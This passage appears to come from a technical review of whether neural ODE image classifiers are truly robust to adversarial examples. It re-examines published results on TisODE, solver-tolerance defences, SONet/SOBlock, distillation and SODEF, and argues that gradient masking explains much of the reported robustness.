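Yan and colleagues explained the advantage with a standard theorem. If f is continuous in time and satisfies a Lipschitz condition (its outputs differ by at most a fixed multiple of the difference between its inputs), two solutions that start at different points never meet. When the state is a single number, the solution from a slightly altered input therefore stays between the solutions that start on either side of it. They inferred that the output cannot move far, and that convolutional networks lack this protection.

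The theorem does not limit how far apart neighbouring solutions can move. In the earlier example dy/dt = y − y³, the solutions from 0.01 and −0.01 never cross, but one ends near 1 and the other near −1, so an attacker who can change the input by 0.02 can flip the sign of the output. With two or more state components, a solution need not stay between its neighbours, because curves can pass around each other.

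The theorem also applies only to exact solutions. Euler paths can cross if the steps are long enough. For dy/dt = −1.5y, one Euler step of length 1 takes 0.8 to −0.4 and 0.9 to −0.45, which reverses their order.

A bound on the separation does exist, and Yan and colleagues state it in their appendix. If C is the Lipschitz constant of f, then

‖z₁(T) − z₂(T)‖ ≤ e^(CT) · ‖z₁(0) − z₂(0)‖

This bound does not favour neural ODEs. A residual block adds f to its input once, so it can enlarge a difference by a factor of at most 1 + C, which is less than e^C. With C = 5 and T = 1, the limit is 6 for the residual block, about 58 for ten Euler steps and about 148 for the exact solution. Continuous time therefore provides no protection by itself, although these figures do not predict which network will be more robust, because training gives each one a different f.

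A more useful bound takes into account whether f pushes two states together or apart. Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024), in *Contractivity of Neural ODEs*, use a number μ for which

⟨f(t, u) − f(t, v), u − v⟩ ≤ μ · ‖u − v‖²

holds for all states u and v, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Differences between exact solutions then grow by a factor of at most e^(μT). Unlike C, μ can be negative. For dy/dt = −1.5y over a time of 1, the first bound allows a factor of 4.48, while the second gives the exact factor of 0.223. A designer who wants robustness from the equation has to control something like μ, and non-crossing curves do not do this.

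#### TisODE

Yan and colleagues also proposed the time-invariant steady neural ODE, or TisODE. It removes time as an input to f and adds a penalty to the training loss:

L_ss = Σᵢ ‖ ∫ from T to 2T of |f(zᵢ(t))| dt ‖

The sum runs over the training images, and the penalty is small when the state barely moves after the output time T. When f does not depend on time, a solution that starts further along the same curve follows the same path but reaches each point earlier. If the altered input lies a little further along the original curve, its output is the state that the original would reach shortly after T, which the penalty keeps close to the original output.

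Most altered inputs do not lie on the original curve. For dy/dt = y − y³, the penalty is close to zero after long enough integration, but inputs on either side of zero still end up in different classes.

In the table above, TisODE improved on the plain neural ODE by between 0.2 and 2.7 percentage points. A much larger difference appeared on MNIST after adversarial training with FGSM at ε = 0.3:

| Attack at ε = 0.3 | Convolutional network | Neural ODE | TisODE |
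|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.4% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| PGD | 5.3% | 12.3% | 78.9% |

The first two networks had learned gradient masking in training, so they defeated FGSM but remained easy to fool. TisODE may have avoided this, or it may have masked the gradient from PGD as well. A gradient-free attack could have helped to show which had happened.

Yan and colleagues also combined TisODE with random resizing and padding of the input, and reported 66.0% accuracy against PGD at ε = 0.3. They do not describe averaging the gradient over these random changes, so this figure could be too high for a reason unrelated to the solver.

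### The step-size argument and accuracy that hardly falls

Chu, Wei and Zhao (2020), in *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, attributed the robustness of neural ODEs to their small steps. Suppose two inputs differ by d₀ and the network takes n Euler steps of length h. If K is the Lipschitz constant of f, each step enlarges the difference by a factor of at most 1 + hK, so

|dₙ| ≤ (1 + hK)ⁿ · |d₀| ≤ e^(nhK) · |d₀|

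A residual network whose layers satisfy the Lipschitz condition also has this bound, because both inequalities hold for any positive step length h. Chu and colleagues argued that a residual network loses the bound because its step length is 1, while an adaptive solver approximately keeps it, but they also note that the constant does not depend on h.

The bound is also too loose to be useful here. It depends on the total time nh, which was 100 for the MNIST networks and 500 for the CIFAR-10 networks. Even with K = 0.1, the bound allows a difference to grow by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹ over a total time of 500.

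Their experiment gives little support to the step-size explanation. They trained eleven 56-layer residual networks with step lengths from 1 to 10⁻¹⁰ and found no clear gain in robustness. But reducing the step length without adding layers also shortens the total time, so these networks did not approach a neural ODE over a fixed interval.

They then attacked neural ODEs that used the Dopri5 solver. Before the attack, accuracy was 99.05% on MNIST and 69.94% on CIFAR-10, where their ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, had 89.60%. PGD took 40 steps of size 0.01 from a random starting point.

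| Neural ODE, attack | Smallest limit | Second | Third | Largest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ε = 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5), FGSM | 97.50% | 97.46% | 97.52% | 97.48% |
| MNIST, PGD | 93.62% | 90.55% | 84.64% | 75.23% |
| CIFAR-10 (ε = 8, 12, 16, 20 /255), FGSM | 60.70% | 60.65% | 60.67% | 60.67% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 59.15% | 56.93% | 53.58% | 49.53% |

PGD reduced the ResNet50 to 0% at every limit on both datasets.

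The MNIST accuracies reported at ε = 0.5, 97.48% under FGSM and 75.23% under PGD, are far above the true robust accuracy. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network assigns that grey image to one class, so its robust accuracy is at most about 11%, the share of the most common digit in the test set. PGD's failure may come partly from its settings, since 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4 from its random start.

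The two FGSM rows barely change as the perturbation limit grows. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stays within 0.05 percentage points while the limit grows by a factor of 2.5. A robust network would also give flat rows, but PGD found errors that FGSM missed. At 20/255, accuracy was 11 points lower under PGD than under FGSM.

Zero gradients could produce this pattern, because FGSM leaves the affected images unchanged at every limit. If most images had zero gradients and the others already failed at 8/255, accuracy would drop once and then stay level. This is plausible because the integration time is 500, long enough for a contraction rate of about 0.21 to make a gradient round to zero in single precision. The gradients could also have vanished because the probabilities saturated in the cross-entropy loss. Either cause would leave PGD's images close to their random starting points. Chu and colleagues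 did not report gradient sizes or a comparison with random noise, so we cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

Chu and colleagues ran one gradient-free test, Boundary Attack. It starts from an image that the network misclassifies and moves towards the original in small random steps, keeping only those that preserve the wrong decision. The attack had almost no effect on the MNIST network, but they acknowledge that the CIFAR-10 network seems to fail under it. They allowed only 1,000 queries, which is few for a random search over thousands of pixel values, so the attack probably did not reach full strength. When an attack that uses only the network's decisions succeeds and attacks with full access to the network mostly fail, gradient masking is a likely cause.

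Despite this, Chu and colleagues ranked their neural ODE above three adversarially trained networks, because it kept 59.06% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, while the others kept between 41.61% and 44.72%. Huang and colleagues compared solvers in the same year and attributed the robustness of ODE-based networks mainly to adaptive step sizes. *Robust Prototypical Few-Shot Organ Segmentation with Regularized Neural-ODEs* (2022) presents non-crossing curves and gradient masking as alternative explanations for the "intrinsic robustness" of neural ODEs. Masking can explain a high score against gradient-based attacks, but not real robustness.

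### Loosening the tolerance

In *On the Robustness to Adversarial Examples of Neural ODE Image Classifiers*, Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues (2019) trained neural ODEs with Dopri5 at a tolerance of 0.001, then changed the tolerance for testing. They attacked with ten PGD steps, starting from the original image. The attack used the same tolerance as the test, so the attacker knew the tolerance. The table shows the results for the CIFAR-10 network in which the neural ODE did most of the computation.

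| Tolerance | Error on clean images | PGD success, ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.1% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 9.2% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 9.3% | 50% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10.6% | 35% | 89% | 99% |
| 1 | 11.3% | 28% | 81% | 97% |

At the smallest perturbation limit, loosening the solver's tolerance from 0.0001 to 1 reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 28% and raised the error on unattacked inputs by about two percentage points. The benefit was much smaller at ε = 0.03, close to the usual limit of 8/255, and almost gone at ε = 0.05.

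Carrara and colleagues suggested that a less accurate solution blurs the boundaries between classes and weakens the perturbation as it passes through the network. In support, they found that the states of the clean and attacked images were closer together at looser tolerances. But they made new adversarial images for each tolerance. If a loose tolerance gave PGD worse gradients, the images would be less damaging and the distance would shrink for that reason. They could have avoided this by running the same perturbed images at every tolerance, though those images would have been tailored to the tolerance used to make them. A gradient-free attack at each tolerance would have been a better test.

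In 2021 the same group repeated the comparison with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's decision. *Defending Neural ODE Image Classifiers from Adversarial Attacks with Tolerance Randomization* reports that, with matching tolerances, the attack succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images at every setting. The mean perturbation, as the paper measures it, grew about sixfold as the tolerance rose from 0.0001 to 1. This could mean the network had become more robust, or the attack had become worse at finding small perturbations.

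On MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 69.7% over the same range. The attack had a limit on iterations but none on the size of the perturbation. Without a size limit, an adversarial input always exists, since the attacker could replace the digit with a different one. The drop therefore shows that the search became harder, which isn't enough to conclude that the network became more robust.

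### Randomising the tolerance

An attacker who learns a fixed tolerance can use the same value, so the 2021 paper makes the tolerance random. For each image, the defender runs the network up to 20 times with tolerances drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹. If too few runs agree on a class, the defender rejects the image as adversarial.

Carrara and colleagues tested this against Carlini–Wagner images made at the training tolerance of 0.001. The attacker had full access to the network but did not know about the defence. On CIFAR-10, when all 20 runs had to agree, the detector accepted 92.5% of the clean images and 15% of the adversarial ones.

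Changing the tolerance changes the deployed function, so testing images at a different tolerance from the one used to make them amounts to a transfer attack between closely related models. The Carlini–Wagner attack also tends to leave images just past the class boundary, where a slight change in the function can restore the correct decision. The attack has a parameter, κ, that pushes images further past the boundary. A larger κ would probably have made the images fool the model at more tolerances, but the published settings do not include its value.

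A follow-up article, *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural ODE Image Classifiers* (2022), considers an attacker who can also choose a tolerance. It tests five attack tolerances against five defence tolerances. It leaves out images on which the attack failed with matching tolerances, so the success rate is 100% whenever the two match. With different tolerances, the attack failed on up to 78.3% of the MNIST images and 66.2% of the CIFAR-10 images. The attacker had prepared for the wrong tolerance in those cases, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the tolerance secret. It does not test the detector against an attacker who knows the range of random tolerances.

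Such an attacker needs one image that works at many tolerances. If g_τ is the network's output at tolerance τ, the attacker should increase the average loss over the defender's distribution of τ, and can estimate its gradient with m random draws:

(1/m) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(g_τᵢ(x′), y)

This is EOT with the tolerance as the random quantity. A gradient from one tolerance can point the wrong way at another. In the earlier example dy/dt = −1.5y, one Euler step gives −0.5x and two give 0.0625x, so an attacker who wants a higher output must lower x at a loose tolerance and raise it at a tighter one. If both cases are equally likely, the average slope is about −0.22, so lowering x raises the output on average. An image has thousands of pixels, and many changes may help at several tolerances at once, so averaging favours those changes. To pass the detector, the attacker must also make the runs give the same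 wrong class, for example by targeting a chosen class with a large κ.

Carrara and colleagues did not run this attack in either paper, but suggested that it would take a lot of computation. Their Carlini–Wagner attack used up to 100 iterations in each of five search rounds, or about 500 gradients per image. Averaging over 20 tolerances would raise this to about 10,000, which would be slow but feasible for a test on a few hundred images.

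## SONet and SOBlock: robustness that appeared only with adaptive solvers

Huang and colleagues tried to build neural ODEs that resist attacks without adversarial training. Their networks were more accurate under PGD than an adversarially trained network of similar size, but lost most or all of their accuracy under two other attacks. Huang and colleagues concluded that the adaptive solver had masked the gradient. Their main evidence is a comparison of solvers. The experiments leave little doubt that PGD overestimated the networks' robustness, but they do not establish how much of the overestimate the adaptive steps caused.

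### The skew-symmetric block and its stability theorem

A residual block usually contains two layers. The first turns the state x into an intermediate result z, and the second turns z into a correction to x. Huang and colleagues let x and z change together over time:

dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx)

dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz)

Here W is a weight matrix, Wᵀ is its transpose, σ is the activation function and γ is a small damping factor. The input sets x(0), and the output is z at the end time T. The matrix that acts on the pair (x, z) is skew-symmetric, meaning it equals the negative of its transpose.

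The purpose of this design is easiest to see without σ and the damping. The squared length of the pair (x, z) then changes at the rate

2x · (−Wᵀz) + 2z · (Wx) = 0

because the two terms cancel. The equation can rotate the pair but cannot lengthen it. The difference between two solutions follows the same equation, so it keeps its length too. In all blocks except the last, z starts as a copy of x. A small change to the input therefore enters the pair twice, and the output can move by at most √2 times that change.

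The theorem covers the nonlinear case. If σ is strictly increasing and γ is small but positive, then for every distance δ there is a radius ε(δ) such that two inputs within ε(δ) of each other have outputs within δ, whatever the end time T. This improves on the general bound for neural ODEs, e^(CT), which grows with T.

However, the theorem does not guarantee robustness to a perturbation of any particular size, because it gives no value for ε(δ). It would still hold if ε(δ) were a thousand times smaller than 8/255, the amount an attacker may change each pixel. The theorem also doesn't cover the layers after the block, which can turn a small δ into a different decision.

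One step of the proof is also wrong as stated. The proof shows that the eigenvalues of the equation's Jacobian (the matrix of its slopes) have negative real parts at every state, and concludes that the length of (x, z) never grows. This does not follow when σ is nonlinear. The networks use LeakyReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative values by a small number, often 0.01. Suppose x and z are single numbers, W = 1, γ = 0 and both start at 1. Then

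dx/dt = −0.01z and dz/dt = x

At time 1, x is about 0.99 and z is about 1.99, so the length has grown from 1.41 to 2.22. An input of 0 stays at 0, so a difference of 1 between two inputs has become a difference of 1.99 between the outputs, which is more than the factor of √2 in the proof. A very small positive γ barely changes these numbers. The example is consistent with the theorem itself, because the output never exceeds about ten times the input, however long the equation runs, but a block that can enlarge a perturbation tenfold offers little protection.

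The experiments also depart from the theorem's conditions. Huang and colleagues set γ to 0 by default, and their blocks contain a normalisation layer that the theorem leaves out. The theorem concerns the exact solution of the equation, while the network approximates it with a solver. In the simple rotating case, one Euler step of length 1 multiplies the length of the pair by √(1 + w²), where w is the speed of rotation. For w = 3, that is a factor of about 3.2. A coarse solver can therefore lose the equation's stability, which would change the model as well as the measurement.

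### High accuracy under PGD

Huang and colleagues built two networks from ResNet10, a residual network with ten layers. SONet replaces the first layer, the four residual blocks and the final layer with skew-symmetric ODE blocks. SOBlock replaces only the first layer, with one such block. Both solve their equations with Dopri5 at a loose tolerance of 0.1.

They trained SONet and SOBlock on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. For comparison, they trained ResNet10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a network when a small change to the input changes its output. The weight of this penalty, 1/λ, sets the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. PGD started from the original image and took steps of 0.003 within a limit of 0.031. The table gives results for the wider, 64-channel versions of the networks.

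| Network | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% |
| ResNet10, TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 82.74% | 37.64% | 35.78% |
| ResNet10, TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% |

With 20 steps, SOBlock beat the more robust TRADES network by 17 percentage points, and its clean accuracy was 15 points higher. That would be a remarkable result for one new layer and no adversarial training. SOBlock's advantage was smaller, 64.70% compared with 57.28%, under an attack that limits the Euclidean length of the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel.

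The last column already gives reason for doubt. Twenty steps of 0.003 add up to 0.06, almost twice the limit, so PGD could reach the edge of the allowed range. The 980 further steps lowered the score by less than two points on the TRADES networks but by 37 points on SONet, which means that PGD had been making slow or erratic progress on SONet. After 1,000 steps, SONet scored well below both TRADES networks, so the claim to beat adversarial training then depended on SOBlock.

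SOBlock's loss of only seven points does not make its remaining accuracy more credible. More PGD steps help when the gradient is noisy or valid only over short distances. But PGD began at the original image with no random change, so if the gradient there is exactly zero, the attack stays at that image whether it runs for 20 steps or 1,000.

### Fixed and adaptive solvers compared

To find the source of the robustness, Huang and colleagues trained versions with different solvers. For this comparison they placed the SOBlock in a much larger residual network, WRN-34-10, which explains the higher accuracies. They also tested ODENet, a neural ODE without the skew-symmetric design. They ran Euler's method and RK4 with a fixed step length of 1.

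| Solver | SOBlock, PGD 20 | SOBlock, PGD 1,000 | ODENet, PGD 20 | ODENet, PGD 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RK4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 71.20% | 63.20% | 42.69% | 13.14% |
| Dopri5, tolerance 0.01 | 64.66% | 46.40% | 37.20% | 8.36% |
| Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 63.87% | 46.20% | 36.19% | 7.75% |

Clean accuracy varied little with the solver, from 92% to 95% for SOBlock and from 87% to 88% for ODENet. Two other adaptive solvers, Bosh3 and adaptive Heun, also gave SOBlock high scores, between 57.68% and 67.06% under the 20-step attack.

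The zeros count against the stability theorem as an explanation. The RK4 network has the same skew-symmetric equation as the Dopri5 network, and RK4 is a fairly accurate method. If the equation had made the network robust, the RK4 version should have kept some of that robustness. ODENet is further evidence, since it scored 42.69% with Dopri5 despite lacking the skew-symmetric design.

Huang and colleagues infer that the adaptive step length is responsible. To show how it might act, they recorded the times at which Dopri5 placed its steps in an ODENet during a PGD attack. Besides the shifts at tolerances of 0.1 and 0.001 described earlier, the two inner points moved at a tolerance of 0.01, from 0.155 and 0.827 after one iteration to 0.149 and 0.789 after 1,000. In their conference slides, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2021) describe these changes as "confounding the gradients" and state that the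 effect weakens as the tolerance tightens.

The recording only partly supports this. The first inner point moved less at tighter tolerances, by 0.018, 0.006 and 0.003, but the largest shift overall, 0.038, occurred at the middle tolerance. The shifts were also spread over 1,000 iterations, so the steps hardly changed from one iteration to the next. The shifts confirm that the solver's steps depend on the input. Showing that this dependence gave PGD a wrong direction would require comparing the gradient with the actual change in loss after a small change to the input, a comparison Huang and colleagues do not report.

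### The attacks that succeeded

Huang and colleagues then attacked the original ResNet10-based SONet and SOBlock with a version of the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack and with SPSA. Both attacks had the same limit of 0.031.

| Network (64 channels) | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| SONet | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 0% | 11.68% |
| ResNet10, TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 35.78% | 69.97% |
| ResNet10, TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 39.77% | 65.97% |

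The CW attack succeeded against SOBlock on every test image, so SOBlock's true robust accuracy at this limit is 0%, and the 62.35% under PGD was entirely measurement error. SONet's true robust accuracy is at most 11.20%. The narrower, 32-channel SONet also fell to 0% under CW.

The SPSA results are equally strong evidence, because SPSA was a weak attack here. It ran for 20 iterations with 32 samples each, or about 1,280 network outputs per image if each sample takes two. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, that gives only a rough estimate of the gradient. On the more robust TRADES network, accuracy was 65.97% under SPSA and 45.24% under 20-step PGD, as one would expect when SPSA sees only the network's outputs. On SOBlock, accuracy was 11.68% under SPSA and 62.35% under PGD. PGD had full access to the network but did far worse than SPSA did with a rough estimate, which is hard to explain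 unless the gradient PGD used was bad.

These results also show that the solver had not made the ResNet10-based SOBlock more robust, since no robustness remained. Huang and colleagues report no CW or SPSA results for the larger networks in the solver comparison or for the plain ODENet. A similar collapse seems likely in those networks, but this is an inference from the ResNet10-based SOBlock.

### Did the adaptive steps cause the masking?

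Huang and colleagues trained a new network for each solver instead of changing the solver in one trained network, so the differences in measured robustness could come from the weights as well as the solvers. Training with Dopri5 may have led to weights with very small gradients, and PGD might fail against such weights even if the attacker differentiated a fixed-step solver. The paper also gives only one figure for each case and doesn't report how much it varies between training runs, so the smaller differences, such as those between tolerances for Bosh3 (66.00%, 67.06% and 65.03%), could be due to chance.

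The fixed-step and adaptive networks differ in more than their step-size rule. The recorded steps run from time 0 to time 1, so a fixed step of 1 presumably covers the whole interval. With γ = 0, one Euler step turns the block into an ordinary residual block. A closer control would have been RK4 with two or three fixed steps, about as many as Dopri5 took.

Fixed-step solvers do not always lead to a score of zero. Yan and colleagues measured considerable robustness on MNIST and SVHN with ten Euler steps, although those datasets are easier. *Meta-Solver for Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2021) reports that robust accuracy on MNIST differed between several fourth-order Runge–Kutta methods that all use four evaluations of f, and between one Euler step and ten. The Euler comparison used no adaptive steps, so a solver can affect the score in other ways, including by actually changing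 the deployed function.

#### Evidence from tolerance and from the number of solvers

Tightening Dopri5's tolerance by a factor of 100 reduced SOBlock's score under 20-step PGD only from 71.20% to 63.87%, and ODENet's from 42.69% to 36.19%. If jumps between step sequences had misled PGD, the drops should have been much larger, because the jump in the earlier single-number example shrank in proportion to the tolerance. The same applies to the error from treating step lengths as constants, which also becomes small when the solver is accurate.

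With 1,000 steps, the same change in tolerance lowered SOBlock's score from 63.20% to 46.20%, so tolerance had a larger effect on the longer attack. Almost all of that drop came between 0.1 and 0.01, and tightening further to 0.001 lowered the score by only another 0.2 points. Bosh3 showed no steady trend, since its score under the longer attack was lowest at the loosest tolerance. A loose tolerance may therefore account for about 17 points of SOBlock's score under the longer attack, but the other 46 or so need another explanation.

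Comparing SONet with SOBlock raises a similar difficulty. SONet passes the image through six ODE blocks and SOBlock through one. If each adaptive solver damaged the gradient a little, SONet's gradient should be worse. But 1,000 steps of PGD reduced SONet's accuracy to 24.25% and SOBlock's only to 55.43%, so the number of adaptive solvers evidently doesn't determine how badly PGD fails.

It is also unclear how the attack obtained its gradients. Huang and colleagues state in their instructions that the published code uses version 0.0.1 of torchdiffeq, but not whether it back-propagates through the solver's steps or uses the adjoint method. Even if it uses the adjoint method, errors in that method seem unlikely to explain the robustness measured with Dopri5. Dopri5's steps cannot usefully be longer than the single step that RK4 takes across the interval, so its numerical error should not be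 much larger than RK4's, and PGD worked well with RK4.

#### The role of the loss function

The attacks also used different losses. PGD used cross-entropy, while CW and SPSA used the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. Huang and colleagues attribute CW's success to its gradients being more robust than those of cross-entropy. But CW also differentiates through the adaptive solver, so if the solver had distorted the gradient, CW should have been weakened too.

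A short calculation makes this more precise. With g for the logits, p for the class probabilities and y for the correct class, the gradient of cross-entropy is

∇ₓL = Σ pₖ · ∇ₓ(gₖ − g_y), summed over the wrong classes k

If one wrong class has nearly all of the probability not assigned to the correct class, the sum reduces to a single term, which is the gradient of the CW loss multiplied by that class's probability. PGD uses only the sign of each component, so in exact arithmetic both losses would move every pixel the same way. Any error from the solver would affect both equally.

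Rounding can erase the cross-entropy gradient when a network is very confident, and the CW loss avoids this. In single precision, rounding removes part of the gradient once the correct logit exceeds the others by more than about 17. Huang and colleagues trained for 350 passes through the data without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and such training tends to produce very confident networks. They do not report the size of the logits.

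Cross-entropy cannot be the whole explanation either. The Euler and RK4 networks had about the same clean accuracy, and PGD with the same loss broke them completely. Unless training with an adaptive solver made the networks much more confident, the solver must also have contributed.

The CW attack differs from PGD in more than its loss. It minimises the perturbation size and the margin together, and its usual implementation uses Adam, an optimiser that averages recent gradients. Averaging can smooth out errors that change from step to step, as errors from an adaptive solver might. CW could therefore have succeeded even if the solver distorted the gradients somewhat, provided the errors were irregular enough to average out.

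#### An experiment that would separate the causes

The missing experiment would keep the weights fixed and change the solver only for computing the attack. An evaluator would take the SOBlock trained with Dopri5 at a tolerance of 0.1 and compute gradients through a fixed-step solver that gives nearly the same outputs, such as RK4 with ten steps. The evaluator would then test the adversarial images on the original network with Dopri5. This is BPDA with the fixed-step solver as the substitute. A second variation would keep Dopri5 and replace only the loss that PGD uses.

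| PGD on the same trained network | If adaptive steps spoil the gradient | If cross-entropy spoils it |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, gradient through Dopri5 | fails | fails |
| Cross-entropy, gradient through fixed steps | succeeds | fails |
| CW loss, gradient through Dopri5 | fails | succeeds |
| CW loss, gradient through fixed steps | succeeds | succeeds |

Huang and colleagues ran only the first of these four attacks on their networks. If the second and third attacks both succeeded, the solver and the loss would each be necessary for the masking. If those two failed and the fourth succeeded, either the solver or the loss would be enough to cause the masking on its own.

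Another useful test would be to run the Euler-trained weights with Dopri5 and attack that network with ordinary PGD. A robust accuracy of 0% would mean the masking comes from what the network learned while training with an adaptive solver. A high score would mean the adaptive solver masks the gradient regardless of how the network was trained. None of this needs much computation, since the solver is already a setting in the published code.

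The paper's title says the robustness "might be" from obfuscated gradients. Until someone runs these tests, that wording is too cautious about the masking but about right on the cause. The abstract goes beyond the evidence in attributing the robustness of ODE-based networks in general mainly to adaptive steps.

### Longer integration as a rival explanation

In *Improving Neural ODEs via Knowledge Distillation*, Chu, Wei and colleagues (2022) rejected the claim about obfuscated gradients and argued that a neural ODE becomes robust when it integrates over a longer time horizon. The paper mainly presents a training method in which the neural ODE learns to reproduce the class probabilities of a trained ResNet. This raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 63.45% to as much as 88.03%.

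They compared neural ODEs that integrate from 0 to 1 with ones that integrate from 0 to 100. Without distillation, the network with a horizon of 1 was less robust than a ResNet. With distillation, it withstood perturbations of up to about 8/255, and a network with a horizon of 100 withstood them up to 20/255. They also trained a network with a horizon of 500 and no distillation. Under PGD, its accuracy was 25.07% at 8/255 and 20.24% at 20/255.

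Chu and colleagues argue that if adaptive steps produced the robustness, the network with the short horizon should have been robust too. Its low score counts against the idea that any adaptive solver is enough to defeat PGD. The score also conflicts with the 42.69% that Huang and colleagues measured for a plain ODENet over the same interval, though the two networks differed greatly in clean accuracy and may have differed in tolerance. But it is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that only networks with adaptive solvers had high scores.

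An adaptive solver also usually takes more steps over a longer horizon, and the step sequence can change at each one. Contracting dynamics have more time to shrink the gradient. A longer horizon could therefore raise a PGD score by masking the gradient more, and the experiment provides no way to distinguish this from a real gain in robustness.

Horizon alone does not predict the results well, either. Without distillation, the network with a horizon of 100 was less robust than a ResNet. It was clearly robust on CIFAR-10 only with distillation, and even then it did not outperform the ResNet on SVHN. Chu and colleagues mention defensive distillation as a precedent, but the apparent strength of that defence came from its large logits. Their own method differs in that part of its loss uses ordinary class probabilities, which should limit the size of the logits. A test with rescaled logits would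 have shown whether large logits inflated the measured robustness here too.

#### Weak attacks and a nearly flat curve

The attacks were PGD and MI-FGSM, a repeated FGSM that accumulates past gradients as momentum. Both follow gradients through the network, so robustness to them doesn't rule out gradient masking. The attacks also used few steps. By the paper's formula, PGD took 10 steps at 8/255 and 24 at 20/255, each of size 1/255, after a random change to the image. If that change was drawn uniformly from the allowed range, about 40% of the pixels could not have reached the end of the range that raises the loss most, even with a perfect gradient. With a limit of 20/255, for example, a pixel whose change starts at −20/255 can get no further than +4/255.

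The accuracy curve is suspicious in itself. Accuracy fell by 45 points between clean images and a perturbation limit of 8/255, but by less than five more points between 8/255 and 20/255, even though the attack also took more than twice as many steps. Vanishing gradients would produce the same pattern, which Chu and colleagues read as strong robustness. They are also a possible cause of the flat FGSM results that Chu, Wei and Zhao reported in 2020.

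The PGD results from 2020 strengthen the suspicion. The CIFAR-10 network in that paper was probably the same one, since it also had a horizon of 500 and the same clean accuracy of 69.94%.

| PGD settings | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020: 40 steps of 0.01 | 59.15% | 56.93% | 53.58% | 49.53% |
| 2022: 10 to 24 steps of 1/255 | 25.07% | 23.60% | 21.29% | 20.24% |

If so, an attack with fewer and smaller steps reduced measured robust accuracy by 34 points at 8/255. The true value cannot have changed, so the 2020 figure was at least that much too high. A possible reason is that the gradient's signs were valid only over distances shorter than 0.01, although the two papers may also have scaled the images differently. Either way, the result depends so strongly on PGD's settings that there is no reason to think the remaining 25% is real robustness.

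To defend their explanation, Chu and colleagues would need to test networks with different horizons and a fixed-step solver, using both a margin-loss attack and a gradient-free attack. If robust accuracy still rose with the horizon, adaptive steps could not be the reason for the increase. The abstract of the journal version, *Improving neural ordinary differential equations via knowledge distillation* (2024), repeats the claim that distillation together with a longer horizon improves robustness.

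## SODEF: a neural ODE layer added to a robust classifier

SODEF is a neural ODE layer that can be placed on top of a classifier that already resists attacks. Evaluators can attack the same classifier with and without the layer, which makes SODEF's effect easier to judge than that of SONet or of a longer horizon. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021) reported in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* that SODEF raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by four percentage points. Two other groups later attacked the network in different ways, and both found it less robust than the classifier without the layer.

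### A stable equilibrium for each class

In the network, a feature extractor turns the image into a vector z(0), a neural ODE moves this vector for a time T, and a linear layer turns the result z(T) into class scores.

An equilibrium is a state where f is zero, so a solution that starts there stays there. Nearby states return to it if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian J of f at that point has a negative real part. Kang and colleagues wanted the features of each class to lie close to such an equilibrium, so that the ODE layer would shrink any change an attacker caused in them. They point out that the penalty in TisODE does not achieve this. If f is zero everywhere, the penalty is zero, but the layer passes every perturbation on unchanged.

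Computing eigenvalues during training is slow when J is large. Kang and colleagues instead use a theorem about the entries of a matrix. If every diagonal entry is negative and larger in size than all the other entries in its row together, then all eigenvalues have negative real parts. They add three penalties to the classification loss:

α₁ · ‖f(z(0))‖ + α₂ · exp(Σᵢ Jᵢᵢ) + α₃ · exp(Σᵢ (−|Jᵢᵢ| + Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Jᵢⱼ|))

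The first penalty keeps the features close to an equilibrium, the second pushes the diagonal entries to be negative, and the third pushes them to outweigh the rest of their rows. The theorem requires the last two conditions to hold in every row, but the penalties only sum over the rows, so some rows could violate them. In a plot of one trained SODEF, all eigenvalues had negative real parts, while many of a plain neural ODE's eigenvalues had positive real parts.

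The last layer keeps the equilibria of different classes apart. Its weights are fixed unit vectors, one per class, that point as far from each other as possible. With ten classes, the angle between any two is about 96 degrees (a cosine of −1/9).

None of this guarantees robustness to a perturbation of a given size, because a difference can shrink slowly even when the eigenvalues are negative. In their existence proof, Kang and colleagues use f(z) = −β(z − z*) around an equilibrium z* and allow β to be as small as necessary. With β = 0.01 and T = 5, 95% of a perturbation remains after the layer.

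The ODE layer receives the features only after the extractor has processed the attacked image. If the attack has already moved them into the region that flows to another class's equilibrium, the layer moves them toward that equilibrium, and faster contraction does not correct the error. As in the earlier example dy/dt = y − y³, a stable layer can push states away from a class boundary without moving the boundary. Any real gain from SODEF therefore has to come from where training places the boundaries between these regions.

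### Results of the separate attacks

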